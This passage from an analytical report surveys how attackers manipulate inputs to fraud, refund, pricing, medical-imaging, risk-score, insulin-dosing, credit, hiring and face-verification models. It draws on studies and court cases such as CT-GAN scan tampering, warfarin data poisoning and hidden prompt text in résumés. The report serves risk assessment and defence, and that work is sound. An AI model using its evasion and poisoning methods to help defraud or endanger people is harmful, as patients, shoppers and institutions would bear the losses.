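|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 18% | 24% | 28% |
| Neural network | 19% | about 79% | 97% |

An assessor who compared only the two models' accuracy, or only the share of ordinary fraud each one missed, would have judged them equally safe. If every refusal made a card unusable, the thief would have used up about 2,880 cards against the forest and about 120 against the network. A random forest was less resistant in a test on 250,000 real European card payments from 2013, where attacks that controlled a quarter of the features succeeded 64% to 69% of the time. The features in that dataset are anonymous, so the researchers had to choose at random which ones the thief controlled.

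Lunghi and colleagues mention several things their experiment left out that would slow a real fraudster, including categorical features, limits on how often someone can try, and delayed feedback when people review payments. They also balanced the data so that fraudulent and legitimate payments were equally common, and they say the method is no immediate threat to any working system.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, show how much an attack's success depends on what the attacker may change. They used a public dataset of 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and tested on a sample of about 11,800. The attacker had white-box access to a neural network. PR-AUC in the table measures how well a model ranks fraudulent payments above honest ones. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.035 on this data.

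| What the attack may change | PR-AUC | Valid records whose prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 0.433 | None |
| Anything within a size limit | 0.075 | 0 |
| As above, with categories kept valid | 0.079 | 93.7 |
| As above, in attacker-controlled fields only | 0.412 | 4.3 |

The counts are averages over three runs. The unrestricted attack almost destroyed the model's ranking, but it used impossible records, such as a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard. When the researchers kept the categories valid and limited the attack to fields a buyer controls, hardly any predictions changed. On this dataset, the useful signals were mostly in fields the buyer can't change. The researchers decided which fields a buyer controls, so another shop can't assume the figure applies to its own model.

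The low count of 4.3 is compatible with the high success rates in Lunghi and colleagues' experiments. Zeng and colleagues required every change to be small, whereas Lunghi and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker could pick any value allowed by the rule against extremes. Free choice is the more realistic assumption for a thief with a stolen card. *Foe for Fraud* (2025), another laboratory study, assumes access to data that few thieves could obtain, because it prepares attacks on one model and tries them on another trained on the same dataset.

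### Automated refund decisions

A refund model predicts whether a customer's claim is honest, and some systems pay immediately if the score is good enough. The customer writes the explanation, chooses the reason for the claim and supplies the photograph. In a law firm's briefing, *The Rise Of AI-generated Damage Claims*, Leino (2025) says that automated systems often issue refunds before anyone inspects the goods and that platforms generally trust buyers' images. Fraud using fake photographs now takes much less skill because of image generators.

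The best-documented case is from China. *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (Li, 2025) reports that a customer bought eight live crabs, said six had arrived dead and sent photographs and videos. The seller, Gao, refunded 195 yuan ($27). She then noticed that the crabs' legs were oddly stiff and that one video showed two males and four females while another showed three of each. Police found that the customer had made a synthetic video on a mobile phone. They detained the customer for eight days, and Gao recovered the money.

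Most other reported cases are suspected rather than proven. Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims* (2026) describes a British maker of custom mugs who received a picture of fragments that "didn't even add up to make a mug". She asked for more pictures and got no reply, but nobody has shown that the customer did anything unlawful. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* reports a similar claim for torn sheets. One photograph had an AI watermark, and the customer did not respond when staff asked for a video call. Financial Express' *When customers are deceivers* reports that a sudden rise in complaints about smashed cakes at the Indian delivery company Zomato led to an investigation, which found that many of the complaints used AI-edited images.

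All these people were caught because of an obvious mistake or an unusual number of claims. Better forgeries would be missing from the record, so these cases are a poor guide to how good the typical fake is. The cases show that false photographs can get money out of a refund process, but they are weak evidence about models, because Gao approved the crab refund herself and staff dealt with the claim for the sheets. A shop would have to test how often such photographs deceive an automated model.

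Most figures for the scale of the problem come from companies that sell protection. The marketing chief of Forter, a fraud-prevention company, writes in TechRadar's *AI image tools* that over Christmas 2025 Forter stopped a $1.5 million operation that used altered pictures of damage. Media Drum World puts what appears to be the same operation at more than $1 million. The National Retail Federation and Happy Returns, which handles returns for shops, estimate that about 14% of all US retail returns are fraudulent. Their estimate covers every kind of fraud, including worn clothes and false claims of non-delivery, so it can't be used as a rate for fake photographs. A survey by the UK fraud-prevention body Cifas and the University of Portsmouth found that one in 40 consumers admitted making a false refund claim. That figure includes false claims made without altered photographs, and it leaves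 out people who didn't admit theirs.

The fraud can pay even when most claims fail. Suppose somebody buys a lamp for $60, claims that it arrived broken, keeps it and resells it for $54. With a refund they make $54, and without one they lose $6. If a share *p* of their claims succeeds, the average profit per claim is

54 − 60 + 60*p* = 60*p* − 6

They break even when one claim in ten succeeds. A customer who wanted the lamp anyway risks at most losing their account if the claim fails. To try again, the buyer has to buy something else, but they can move between shops that don't share records. If the shop never asks for the lamp back, it may never learn that the lamp was intact. In the UK, a false claim can be fraud even if only software processes it, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to a system or device.

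### Dynamic pricing and demand forecasting

A demand model forecasts how many units a shop will sell. A pricing model may combine that forecast with the remaining stock and competitors' prices. Outsiders can influence all three inputs, since bots can put goods in baskets and competitors set their own prices.

Suppose the invented shop has 50 games consoles and bots hold 40 of them in baskets, renewing each hold when it expires. Customers buy the other ten. A demand forecast will be too high if it counts items added to baskets and too low if it counts completed sales. A pricing rule that responds to low stock may raise the price of the last ten. A competitor gains the customers who find the consoles unavailable, and a reseller gains time to find a buyer before paying. Holding goods costs almost nothing if the shop takes no deposit. The shop can detect this within hours if it records which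 baskets expired unpaid, but the false demand stays in its training data unless somebody removes it.

The use of bots to reserve stock is documented, at least for event tickets. In January 2021 the FTC announced its first cases under a 2016 law against ticket bots, accusing three New York brokers of using software to search for and reserve tickets. The cases concerned purchase limits and resale. Such bots could plausibly distort demand forecasts too, but this report has no recorded case of that.

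Manipulation through false prices is better documented. In November 2014, people created fake Amazon listings that offered a $400 PlayStation 4 for less than $100, then asked Walmart to match the price. Some succeeded before Walmart stopped matching prices from marketplace sellers. Shop staff made those decisions, but software that relied on the same listings would have had the same weakness. In 2011, such software accidentally raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to more than $23 million. Two booksellers had based their prices on each other's listings, one charging 0.9983 times the other's price and the other charging 1.2706 times the first's, so each round of updates raised the price by about 27%.

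A large competitor may be able to exploit such responses. In its 2023 antitrust complaint against Amazon, the FTC alleged that an algorithm called Project Nessie identified products whose prices other shops would raise if Amazon did so first. The FTC put Amazon's gain at more than $1 billion. Amazon says the FTC has mischaracterised the tool. If the allegation is right, Amazon did this without false data, since its prices were real offers and its rivals' software responded as designed.

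### Product search

A search model predicts which products shoppers are likely to click on or buy after typing a given phrase. Sellers write the titles, descriptions and keywords, choose the category and supply the pictures. They can also buy their own goods through other people's accounts to create a sales history. Manipulating these inputs can move a product near the top of the page. Repeated attempts are easier here than almost anywhere else in retail, because a seller can change a title, run the search and see the new position without doing anything that looks unusual.

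Fake orders are a recorded problem. In its 2014 prospectus, the Chinese marketplace Alibaba warned investors that sellers might make "phantom" transactions with themselves or collaborators to raise their ratings and search rankings. A company has little reason to volunteer such a weakness, so this disclosure is more persuasive than a vendor's warning, although it includes no success rate. In 2020, many Americans received packets of seeds they hadn't ordered. The US Department of Agriculture said the likely explanation was "brushing", in which a seller sends cheap goods to strangers to post false reviews in their names.

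Changes to a listing can be honest or dishonest, as split orders can. Adding "waterproof" to the description of a waterproof coat helps shoppers find it, but adding it to the description of an ordinary cotton coat deceives them. The marketplace may detect the false description from returns and complaints, but only after some shoppers have bought the coat.

### Cameras at self-checkout

A self-checkout camera system predicts whether a shopper has bagged something without scanning it, or whether the item in view matches the barcode. The shopper controls how the item is held, what covers it, which barcode the scanner sees and how quickly everything moves. A shopper who fools the system gains the price of the unpaid goods. A failed attempt often has little consequence because it looks like an honest mistake, though the shopper must make each attempt in person, in view of staff. A later stock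 count may reveal the loss, but not which shopper caused it.

In May 2020 *Wired* reported on a video of Walmart's anti-theft cameras failing in live use, made by anonymous employees who thought the system worked badly. In one scene a person stacks two packets of sweets, scans the bottom one and bags both without the checkout intervening. The video shows a few chosen failures of one version of the software, so it doesn't show how often such tricks work. Thieves have long used equally simple methods against the checkout itself, such as sticking a cheap item's barcode on an expensive one.

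Adversarial examples can also fool camera systems. In 2019 researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven printed a patterned board that prevented a person detector from finding whoever held it. This was a laboratory result for detecting people, which is a different task from recognising groceries. Stacking two packets is also easier than carrying such a board, which would make a shopper conspicuous to staff.

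### How the six uses compare

The grades in the table apply to manipulation of the whole decision process. For refunds, pricing and self-checkout, the recorded cases mostly involve people or simple rules, and there is less evidence that someone deceived a trained model.

| Use | Outsider's control over inputs | Gain | Ease of retrying | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and recommendations | High: ratings, votes, views and purchases | More sales, or fewer for a rival | Easy with extra accounts | Recorded for fake reviews; demonstrated for fake joint visits; laboratory for optimised fake accounts |
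| Payment-fraud scoring | Partial: purchase details, but not card history | Goods, gift cards or a list of working cards | Quick, but refusals can use up cards | Recorded for card testing; laboratory for attacks that learn the model |
| Automated refunds | High: explanation and photographs | The refund, and often the goods as well | Moderate: each claim needs a purchase | Recorded for one faked video; many other cases only suspected |
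| Pricing and demand | Partial: baskets, reservations and competitors' prices | Scarce stock, a lower price or a rival's customers | Easy where holding goods is free | Recorded for ticket bots and false price matches; distorted forecasts only plausible |
| Product search | High: listing text, pictures and fake orders | A higher place in the results | Very easy for text; fake orders cost money | Recorded for fake orders |
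| Self-checkout cameras | High: position, covering and barcode | Unpaid goods | Moderate: one visit at a time, in person | Recorded for swapped barcodes; demonstrated for missed scans; laboratory for printed patterns |

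## Which health care systems are exposed to manipulated inputs

A health insurer deals with hospitals and doctors it has paid for years, whereas a shop usually knows little about the person who asks for a refund. The same hospital often examines the patient, writes the medical record and sends the bill, so it controls nearly every input to the insurer's model and earns money from the output. Patients, insurers and intruders can alter other inputs, so it helps to separate four uses of predictive models.

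| Use | Who can alter the input | Who could gain | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading images | Staff who take or store scans, or an intruder on the hospital network | A provider paid for treatment, a patient claiming on insurance, an extortionist | Demonstrated for intercepting scans in a hospital; laboratory for deceiving models and doctors |
| Paying and reviewing claims | The provider, who chooses the codes and writes the notes | The provider, and sometimes the patient | Recorded for false codes |
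| Predicting risk from patient records | Doctors, coders and insurers | An insurer paid by risk score, or a patient on a waiting list | Recorded for transplant scores; laboratory for poisoned training data |
| Devices that act on sensor readings | The patient, or an intruder in the meter, phone or network | Seldom anyone financially; somebody who wants to harm or extort | Demonstrated for control of insulin pumps; only analysed on paper for learned dosing models |

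### Invisible noise in medical images

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) started much of the debate with *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They trained three models, one each to recognise diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three started from the same standard network, which other researchers had trained on everyday photographs.

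The first attack was projected gradient descent, run for 20 steps with a size limit of ε = 0.02, which left changes barely visible. The second used an adversarial patch, a pattern that an algorithm designs to fool a model on any image, in any position. For comparison, the researchers also pasted in patches from real images that the model considered most typical of the wrong answer. The table gives each model's accuracy.

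| Images shown to the model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Noise, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

In this experiment, the researchers prepared each black-box attack on a second model with the same architecture as the target, then tried it on the target. This assumes the attacker knows the architecture, so "gray-box" would be a fairer label. Raff and colleagues cite a later evaluation of image attacks in which attackers had realistic, imperfect knowledge and succeeded at rates of 33% or less. Finlayson and colleagues expected attackers to know the architecture because most published medical models used one of a few standard networks.

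Even the patches from real images did more damage than the accuracy figures show. The researchers also measured how well each model ranked diseased images above healthy ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On chest X-rays, this kind of patch lowered the ranking score from 0.94 to 0.54, while accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. A hospital that monitored only accuracy could fail to notice that a model had almost stopped distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones.

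Noise of this kind makes the model's output wrong but leaves the scan looking the same to a doctor. A radiologist who reads the scan independently may therefore reach a different conclusion and expose the attack. That protection is weakest in borderline cases, where specialists disagree with one another anyway. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter only those cases.

### Scans that deceive doctors too

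*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) presents software that adds signs of lung cancer to a three-dimensional CT scan or removes them. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the centre and uses one of two generative networks to fill the gap so that it matches the surrounding tissue. One network, trained on nodules at least 10 mm across, adds a likely cancer. The other, trained on harmless nodules under 3 mm, replaces a cancer with healthy-looking tissue. The software then adds noise like the scanner's own and pastes the cube back.

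Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, read 80 complete scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added cancers, and judged the patient free of cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which cancer had been removed. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of the 20 unaltered scans, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors on the altered ones. A lung cancer model that had won a $1 million competition classified all 30 added cancers as cancer and missed 26 of the 30 removed ones. These counts come from the paper's detailed results; its introduction gives slightly different figures, including a 100% failure rate for the model.

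The radiologists thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. When the researchers told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, they still mistook added cancers for real ones 60% to 70% of the time and failed to detect removals 87% to 90% of the time. These are ranges because the paper gives different figures in different places. Each radiologist saw only five scans of each kind in this second trial, so the rates are rough. The warning also led to false alarms. In a further test, one radiologist recognised all ten scans into which the researchers had simply pasted a real tumour, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

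Other studies suggest that doctors are unreliable at spotting fake medical images. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, altered mammograms so that cancers seemed to appear or disappear. The altered images fooled the model in 69% of the cases it had first judged correctly, and five radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts*, 15 specialists sorted 60 knee X-rays, half of them entirely synthetic, with 61% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. A forger has an easier task inventing a whole knee than altering a known patient's scan, because nobody can compare the invented knee with earlier images.

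In the attack that Mirsky and colleagues describe, the altered scan really does show a cancer and the model reads it correctly, so a more robust model wouldn't solve the problem. The hospital has to establish that the scan hasn't changed since it left the scanner. The standard file format for medical images allows a digital signature for this purpose, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital use one.

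They also tested whether they could get access to scans in a working hospital, with its permission. One night they waited for cleaning staff to open the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the network. They controlled it by Wi-Fi from a waiting room about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the device intercepted the images, which crossed the network unencrypted. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its customers didn't normally encrypt this traffic. The test showed that they could get access to scans on a live network, but the evidence that altered scans mislead doctors comes only from the laboratory.

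### From altered images to billing codes

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that money would motivate attacks on medical models. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. They mention a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence for fraud involving more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If insurers required a model to confirm each diagnosis before they paid, such a doctor could add noise to the images and continue the fraud.

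Besides providers, insurers and drug companies could manipulate images. An insurer could add noise to images of mild eye disease to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company could alter the scans that show whether tumours have shrunk in a trial. Finlayson and colleagues never directly compare the likelihood of fraud and sabotage, but every scenario they describe involves money, so it seems sound to infer that fraud is more likely. A fraudulent provider already holds the images and can profit from every claim, whereas a saboteur usually has to break in and may gain nothing. However, someone seeking money also has reason to choose the easiest method, and entering a false billing code is easier than altering an image.

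*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up article in *Science*, took up this point. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson explains that the group widened its scope because most machine learning in health care at the time processed claims at insurance companies. He accepts "upcoding", billing for a more expensive service or condition than the facts support, as at least a precursor of adversarial attack. Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack* reports that the group knew of no cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care when the article appeared.

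After a visit, a doctor or specialist coder translates the notes into codes for the diagnosis and the service. The insurer's software checks the codes against its rules and past claims, then pays the claim, rejects it or requests more evidence. For example, the software might pay more for a diabetic patient's visit if the claim also lists kidney disease.

| What the provider does | Whether the claim is true | Likely judgement |
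|---|---|---|
| Lists kidney disease that the doctor treated but used to leave off claims | Yes | Legitimate and more complete |
| Writes "chronic kidney disease, stage 3" instead of "poor kidney function" because the software recognises the phrase | Yes, if test results support it | Legitimate, though written for the software |
| Orders an extra test mainly because the result may support a higher code | Yes, but the test may be unnecessary | Disputed |
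| Copies the diagnosis from an old record without assessing it | Possibly | Usually a breach of coding rules |
| Lists kidney disease that the patient doesn't have | No | Fraud if deliberate |

The software may receive the same code in all five cases. Analysing that code can't distinguish the first provider from the last, so an investigator has to consult the notes, the laboratory results or the patient. The manipulation doesn't always favour the provider. Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) reports that doctors sometimes avoid billing for a procedure that would leave the patient with a huge bill.

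Both sides of this exchange now use software. Many hospitals use "ambient scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. In a 2025 policy brief in *npj Digital Medicine*, Dai, Kvedar and Polsky warned of an arms race over medical coding. They cited Riverside Health in Virginia, which documented about 14% more of the diagnoses that affect risk-based payments after it introduced scribes. The increase could reflect conditions that busy doctors used to leave out, exaggerated ones, or both. Finding out would require checking a random sample of patients.

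Insurers have responded with automatic reviews. Cigna announced that from October 2025 it would pay for some high-level office visits at one level lower when the information on the claim didn't justify the code. This gives honest doctors good reason to list every relevant condition, but dishonest doctors can also learn from it which field to falsify. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review certain procedures before patients receive them. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, so they have a financial interest in the result, as providers do, although a clinician has to approve each refusal.

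### Scores calculated from patient records

Risk scores decide who receives scarce treatment and how much an insurer is paid, and both uses have recorded cases of manipulation. Germany's liver transplant scandal, which became public in 2012, involved a formula that anyone could look up. The MELD score estimates how likely a patient with liver disease is to die within three months:

MELD = 6.43 + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine)

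Bilirubin reflects liver function, INR measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine reflects kidney function. A higher score moves the patient up the waiting list. Because dialysis lowers creatinine artificially, the rules assign a creatinine value of 4 to patients who have recently had dialysis.

A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 has a liver transplant priority score of 15. If a doctor falsely reports dialysis, the creatinine term rises from 0 to 13.3 and the score becomes 28. In January 2013, Leipzig University Hospital disclosed that its doctors had falsely reported 37 liver patients as being on dialysis. The doctors knew exactly how the model worked and needed no algorithm to exploit it. The patients they moved up the list benefited at the expense of others, who waited longer for a liver.

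In the United States, private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans receive more money for members who a model predicts will cost more to treat. The model adds up weights for age, sex and diagnoses. In a hypothetical case where a plan receives $1,000 a month multiplied by the member's score, a heart failure diagnosis that adds 0.3 to the score would bring the plan an extra $3,600 a year.

The insurer can search old records for missing diagnoses or send a nurse to the member's home to look for new ones. Both are lawful if the diagnoses are genuine. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in March 2025 that more intensive coding would raise payments to these plans by about $40 billion that year. This figure includes payments for accurate diagnoses that doctors have less reason to record under traditional Medicare, so it isn't an estimate of fraud. In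 January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which runs hospitals and insurance plans, agreed to pay $556 million to settle US government claims that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to records after visits. The settlement did not establish liability.

A diagnosis that nobody treats is a more useful warning sign. In October 2024 the US health department's inspector general reported that about $7.5 billion of payments for 2023 were based on diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments and related record reviews. Diagnoses from 2022 determined those payments, and the members had no other record of care for the conditions that year. Some members may have been sick and gone untreated, while others may never have had the condition, and either possibility deserves an investigation.

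Corrupted records in a model's training data can also affect its later predictions for everyone. In 2018 Matthew Jagielski, Alina Oprea and colleagues tested this kind of attack, called poisoning, on a public dataset of about 5,700 patients used to predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They used an algorithm to choose the values in false records that would do the most damage. When these records made up a fifth of the training data, the predicted dose changed by more than 100% for half the patients. A dose error of that size could cause a dangerous bleed or clot.

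An outsider would struggle to supply a fifth of a hospital's records. A clinic that contributes to a shared dataset might be able to supply that share of it, though a basic comparison between clinics could reveal the attempt. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes experiments that made language models recommend ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease, for whom it can be dangerous. The experiments show that corrupted language models can give harmful advice, but they are poor evidence about models that calculate a dose or a risk score.

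### Devices that act on sensor readings

An insulin dosing system reads a patient's blood sugar and recommends or delivers a dose. The patient may be at home without a doctor nearby, so a false reading can cause harm within hours. With invented settings, suppose that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 50 mg/dL and the target is 110. The system calculates a correction as

dose = (reading − 110) ÷ 50

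The patient's true glucose level is 110 mg/dL, so the right correction dose of insulin is zero. If an attacker changes the reading to 170, the system recommends 1.2 units and the patient's level falls to about 50, which is dangerously low. A reading of 170 is common in people with diabetes, so a check for impossible values wouldn't catch the change.

In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) examined 15 US-approved devices, five of which manage blood sugar. They judged 11 of the 15 vulnerable to false data injection, in which an attacker sends false readings through connected equipment without breaking into the model. The possible harms ranged from vision loss to death.

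They reached this number by studying documents, without attacking any of the devices. For each device, they looked for published attacks on its type of model and known weaknesses in the phones, cameras, meters or servers that connect to it. They identified a specific weakness, and so a plausible route of attack, for 11 devices, but only a general channel such as Bluetooth or the internet for the other four. They also had to guess the algorithm for about half of the devices, although Finlayson and colleagues had expected most medical architectures to become public. Keeping the algorithm secret makes a white-box attack harder for outsiders, but it also hinders independent assessors.

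One of the devices, d-Nav, recommends insulin doses. Mitra and colleagues gave a language model a description of the system and a known flaw in a Wi-Fi router, and the model produced a nine-step attack. The attacker would enter the patient's home network, intercept readings sent from the glucose meter to the cloud, and replace them with values that lead to too much insulin. Nobody has carried out this attack, and it depends on the patient owning a router with that flaw. A patient can also type readings into d-Nav by hand, so someone who wanted to hide poor glucose control from their doctor could enter better numbers.

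There is stronger evidence for attacks on the pumps themselves. In 2011 the security researcher Jay Radcliffe, who has diabetes, showed that he could send wireless commands to his own insulin pump. Mitra and colleagues list two later recalls over similar weaknesses, one affecting more than 90,000 users and the other more than 64,000 pumps. The recalls show that manufacturers took the danger seriously, but not that anyone was attacked. The automated insulin pumps on the market in 2025 didn't use machine learning, according to Mitra and colleagues, but a false sensor reading would still endanger their users.

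A real attack would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 reports of problems with machine learning devices between 2015 and 2024. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% described injuries. Roughly 61% of the problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs, inaccurate readings or missed diagnoses. A falsified glucose reading would probably enter the same database as a meter malfunction. Manufacturers may also have overlooked the possibility of an attack. For more than 65% of the devices, the public approval summary described an inadequate security assessment method or none at all, although the US regulator now expects manufacturers to consider such threats.

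### Whether changing the record would be easier

Raff and colleagues doubt that anyone would alter a scan. They argue that an attacker who could do so unnoticed could get the same result with much less effort by changing the patient's medical record. This objection concerns white-box attacks, which require the most knowledge. They also say that attackers mainly use ransomware against hospitals, because adversarial attacks take a lot of effort for little benefit. Their sources on ransomware date from 2016 and 2018, but later events support the claim. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes a large share of US medical claims. Its owner paid a $22 million ransom, and the breach exposed the data of about 190 million people.

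The objection is convincing for outsiders who want money. Mirsky and colleagues' hospital test supports it, since the device they used to intercept scans also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff within ten minutes. An intruder with those passwords might not need to touch a scan. The case is less clear for someone who wants to harm or frighten a particular patient. If the intruder alters the scan before the radiologist reads it, the radiologist will believe and record the false diagnosis, and later notes will agree with it. If the intruder changes only the written diagnosis, a surgeon who opens the scan before operating may notice the contradiction. Only altering the scan can therefore make the scan and the notes agree on a false diagnosis, but few people would have a reason to try it.

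Insiders differ in what they are allowed to change, so they should not be ranked as a single threat. A doctor who can write a diagnosis does not need to forge an image. The Leipzig doctors, for example, reported dialysis that had never taken place. A technician who handles image files may not be allowed to write a diagnosis, or may be unable to do so without leaving their name in a log, so the scan could be the easier target. An assessor should therefore list what each role can change and whether the system records the change.

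Providers who submit their own claims have lawful access to the record, the codes and the image. They can also submit many claims and learn from each payment or refusal. Raff and colleagues are right that these providers have little reason to use adversarial noise while an insurer's model reads only codes. But submitting a false code, which is easier, is also an attack on a predictive system, because the code is the model's input. An insurer that dismissed the risk because nobody alters scans would overlook false codes, the most common form of manipulation.

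Fraudulent providers might turn from false codes to altered images if insurers began to demand images as proof. A false code would then fail unless the image supported it. The provider could send another patient's image, but Finlayson and colleagues note that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could check for this by comparing each image with the patient's earlier ones and searching its files for duplicates. An image altered with adversarial noise would pass both checks because it would still belong to the right patient. An insurer that plans to use an image model to decide claims therefore has good reason to test the model against altered images first, even if every fraud it has caught so far involved a false code.

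## Recorded attacks in finance, insurance, hiring and identity checks

Banks and insurers dealt with false applications and claims long before they used predictive models, and email providers have fought spammers for decades. Courts, companies and researchers have recorded some of the attackers' methods in detail. Most of these methods involve invented identities, edited pictures or added text, and the attackers seldom needed to know how a model worked.

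### Credit applications

A credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, using the income and employment that applicants report and the borrowing history that credit bureaus hold. Both can be falsified, though the bureau's record looks harder to fake. In February 2013 federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people over a scheme that falsified bureau records. According to the prosecutors, the group invented more than 7,000 identities, gave credit bureaus false information to make these identities look creditworthy, and then borrowed as much as possible without repaying. The group obtained tens of thousands of credit cards, and confirmed losses exceeded $200 million.

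A credit model could have scored every one of these applicants correctly on the data it received, but the credit history in that data was false. The fraud can also affect later models. A lender that fails to recognise an invented borrower will record an ordinary default, and retraining on many such defaults may make the model stricter with honest people who have short credit histories. Raff and colleagues add that a lender can often recover money from an ordinary borrower it approved by mistake, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money to an uncooperative country.

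### Photographs in insurance claims

After a minor car accident, an insurer may use a model to estimate the cost of repairs from photographs that the customer chooses and sends. In 2024 Allianz UK described a claim in which somebody had taken a picture of a van from social media, added a crack to the bumper with editing software and submitted it with a repair bill for more than £1,000. Allianz caught this attempt, so it does not show that a damage model was fooled.

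Someone can make a false claim with an unedited photograph of car damage that happened before the policy began. Tests for altered pixels won't detect this. The insurer would need an earlier photograph of the car or a reliable date for the new one.

### Screening of job applications

Screening models rank applicants by how well their résumés match a job, and applicants control nearly everything in those résumés. Some add keywords or instructions in white text on a white background, which software can read but recruiters can't see. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. Hidden instructions work only on language models, but hidden keywords can also raise the score from an older model that counts matching words. The reported figure includes only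 the attempts ManpowerGroup detected, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Criminal cases in hiring mostly concern identity fraud. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies under stolen identities. Her case is good evidence that applicants using stolen identities get hired, but it doesn't show whether they deceived a screening model.

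### Face verification and the Chinese tax invoices

A face verification system compares a person's face with a photograph on file. Many systems also run a "liveness" check, which asks the person to blink or turn their head to show they are really there. On a mobile phone, however, the person being checked controls the camera.

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that prosecutors charged a pair in Shanghai, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had operated since 2018. The group bought personal details and high-definition photographs on the black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. During the facial recognition check, a modified phone sent the video to the government's platform instead of images from its camera. After passing the check, the group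 used a shell company to issue fake tax invoices to clients.

The usual figure for this crime is misleading. Raff and colleagues write that the attackers fraudulently obtained $77 million, and MITRE (2023) refers to losses of over $77 million. The prosecutors' figure of 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million, was the value of the fake invoices. People who sell false invoices normally charge a fraction of that value. At a hypothetical fee of 2%, the group would have earned about $1.5 million, and the state's loss would depend on how much tax the clients avoided. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* cites the *South China Morning Post* but treats the invoices' value as earnings, saying the pair "allegedly netted" the full 500 million yuan.

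The face-matching model may have worked correctly, since the video showed the face of the person whose identity the group was using. The platform's mistake was to accept a video without checking that it came from a live camera. Raff and colleagues would have preferred fingerprints, or in-person registration followed by a cryptographic key.

Similar fraud appears to have been cheap. Black Hat's *The Living Dead Hacking Mobile Face Recognition SDK* (2023), slides from a security conference, mentions two men who beat a Chinese bank's face recognition in 2019 and opened 76 fake accounts. The slides also list black-market prices of $5 for an identity document and photograph, $300 for software and lessons, and $250 for a modified phone. At those prices, everything needed for 76 accounts would cost $930.

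### Spam and malware filters

Spammers write their own emails and malware authors write their own files, so both control almost the whole input and can usually try again with little effort. However, researchers produced the two best-known cases.

The researchers who copied Proofpoint's email filter trained the copy on scores that the filter wrote into message headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. The entry in the US National Vulnerability Database contains the same account and a warning that an attacker could use the method to deliver malicious emails, but no report of a crime. Raff and colleagues class the case as a disclosure by a third party and consider the risk low because the rest of Proofpoint's detection system remained intact. They base this on Proofpoint's own response, so a customer would want to test it independently.

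The Cylance case was also a public demonstration by researchers. Cylance's antivirus product combined a trained model with a list of trusted programs that prevented false alarms. The security company Skylight Cyber found that the product was biased towards a particular computer game, and added strings of text from the game to malware. Skylight reported in July 2019 that this worked on all ten of the leading malware samples it tried from that May, and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. Raff and colleagues note that anybody could install the product at home and study it, which gave attackers something close to white-box access. They call the trick a rediscovery of the "good word" attack, a 2005 method of getting spam past a filter by adding words typical of legitimate email.

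Neither account reports that criminals used these methods, and they may have had little need to. Raff and colleagues point out that malware writers can buy "packing" tools, which disguise a file's contents and get past antivirus products more easily than an attack designed by an algorithm.

### Eight supposedly real-world cases

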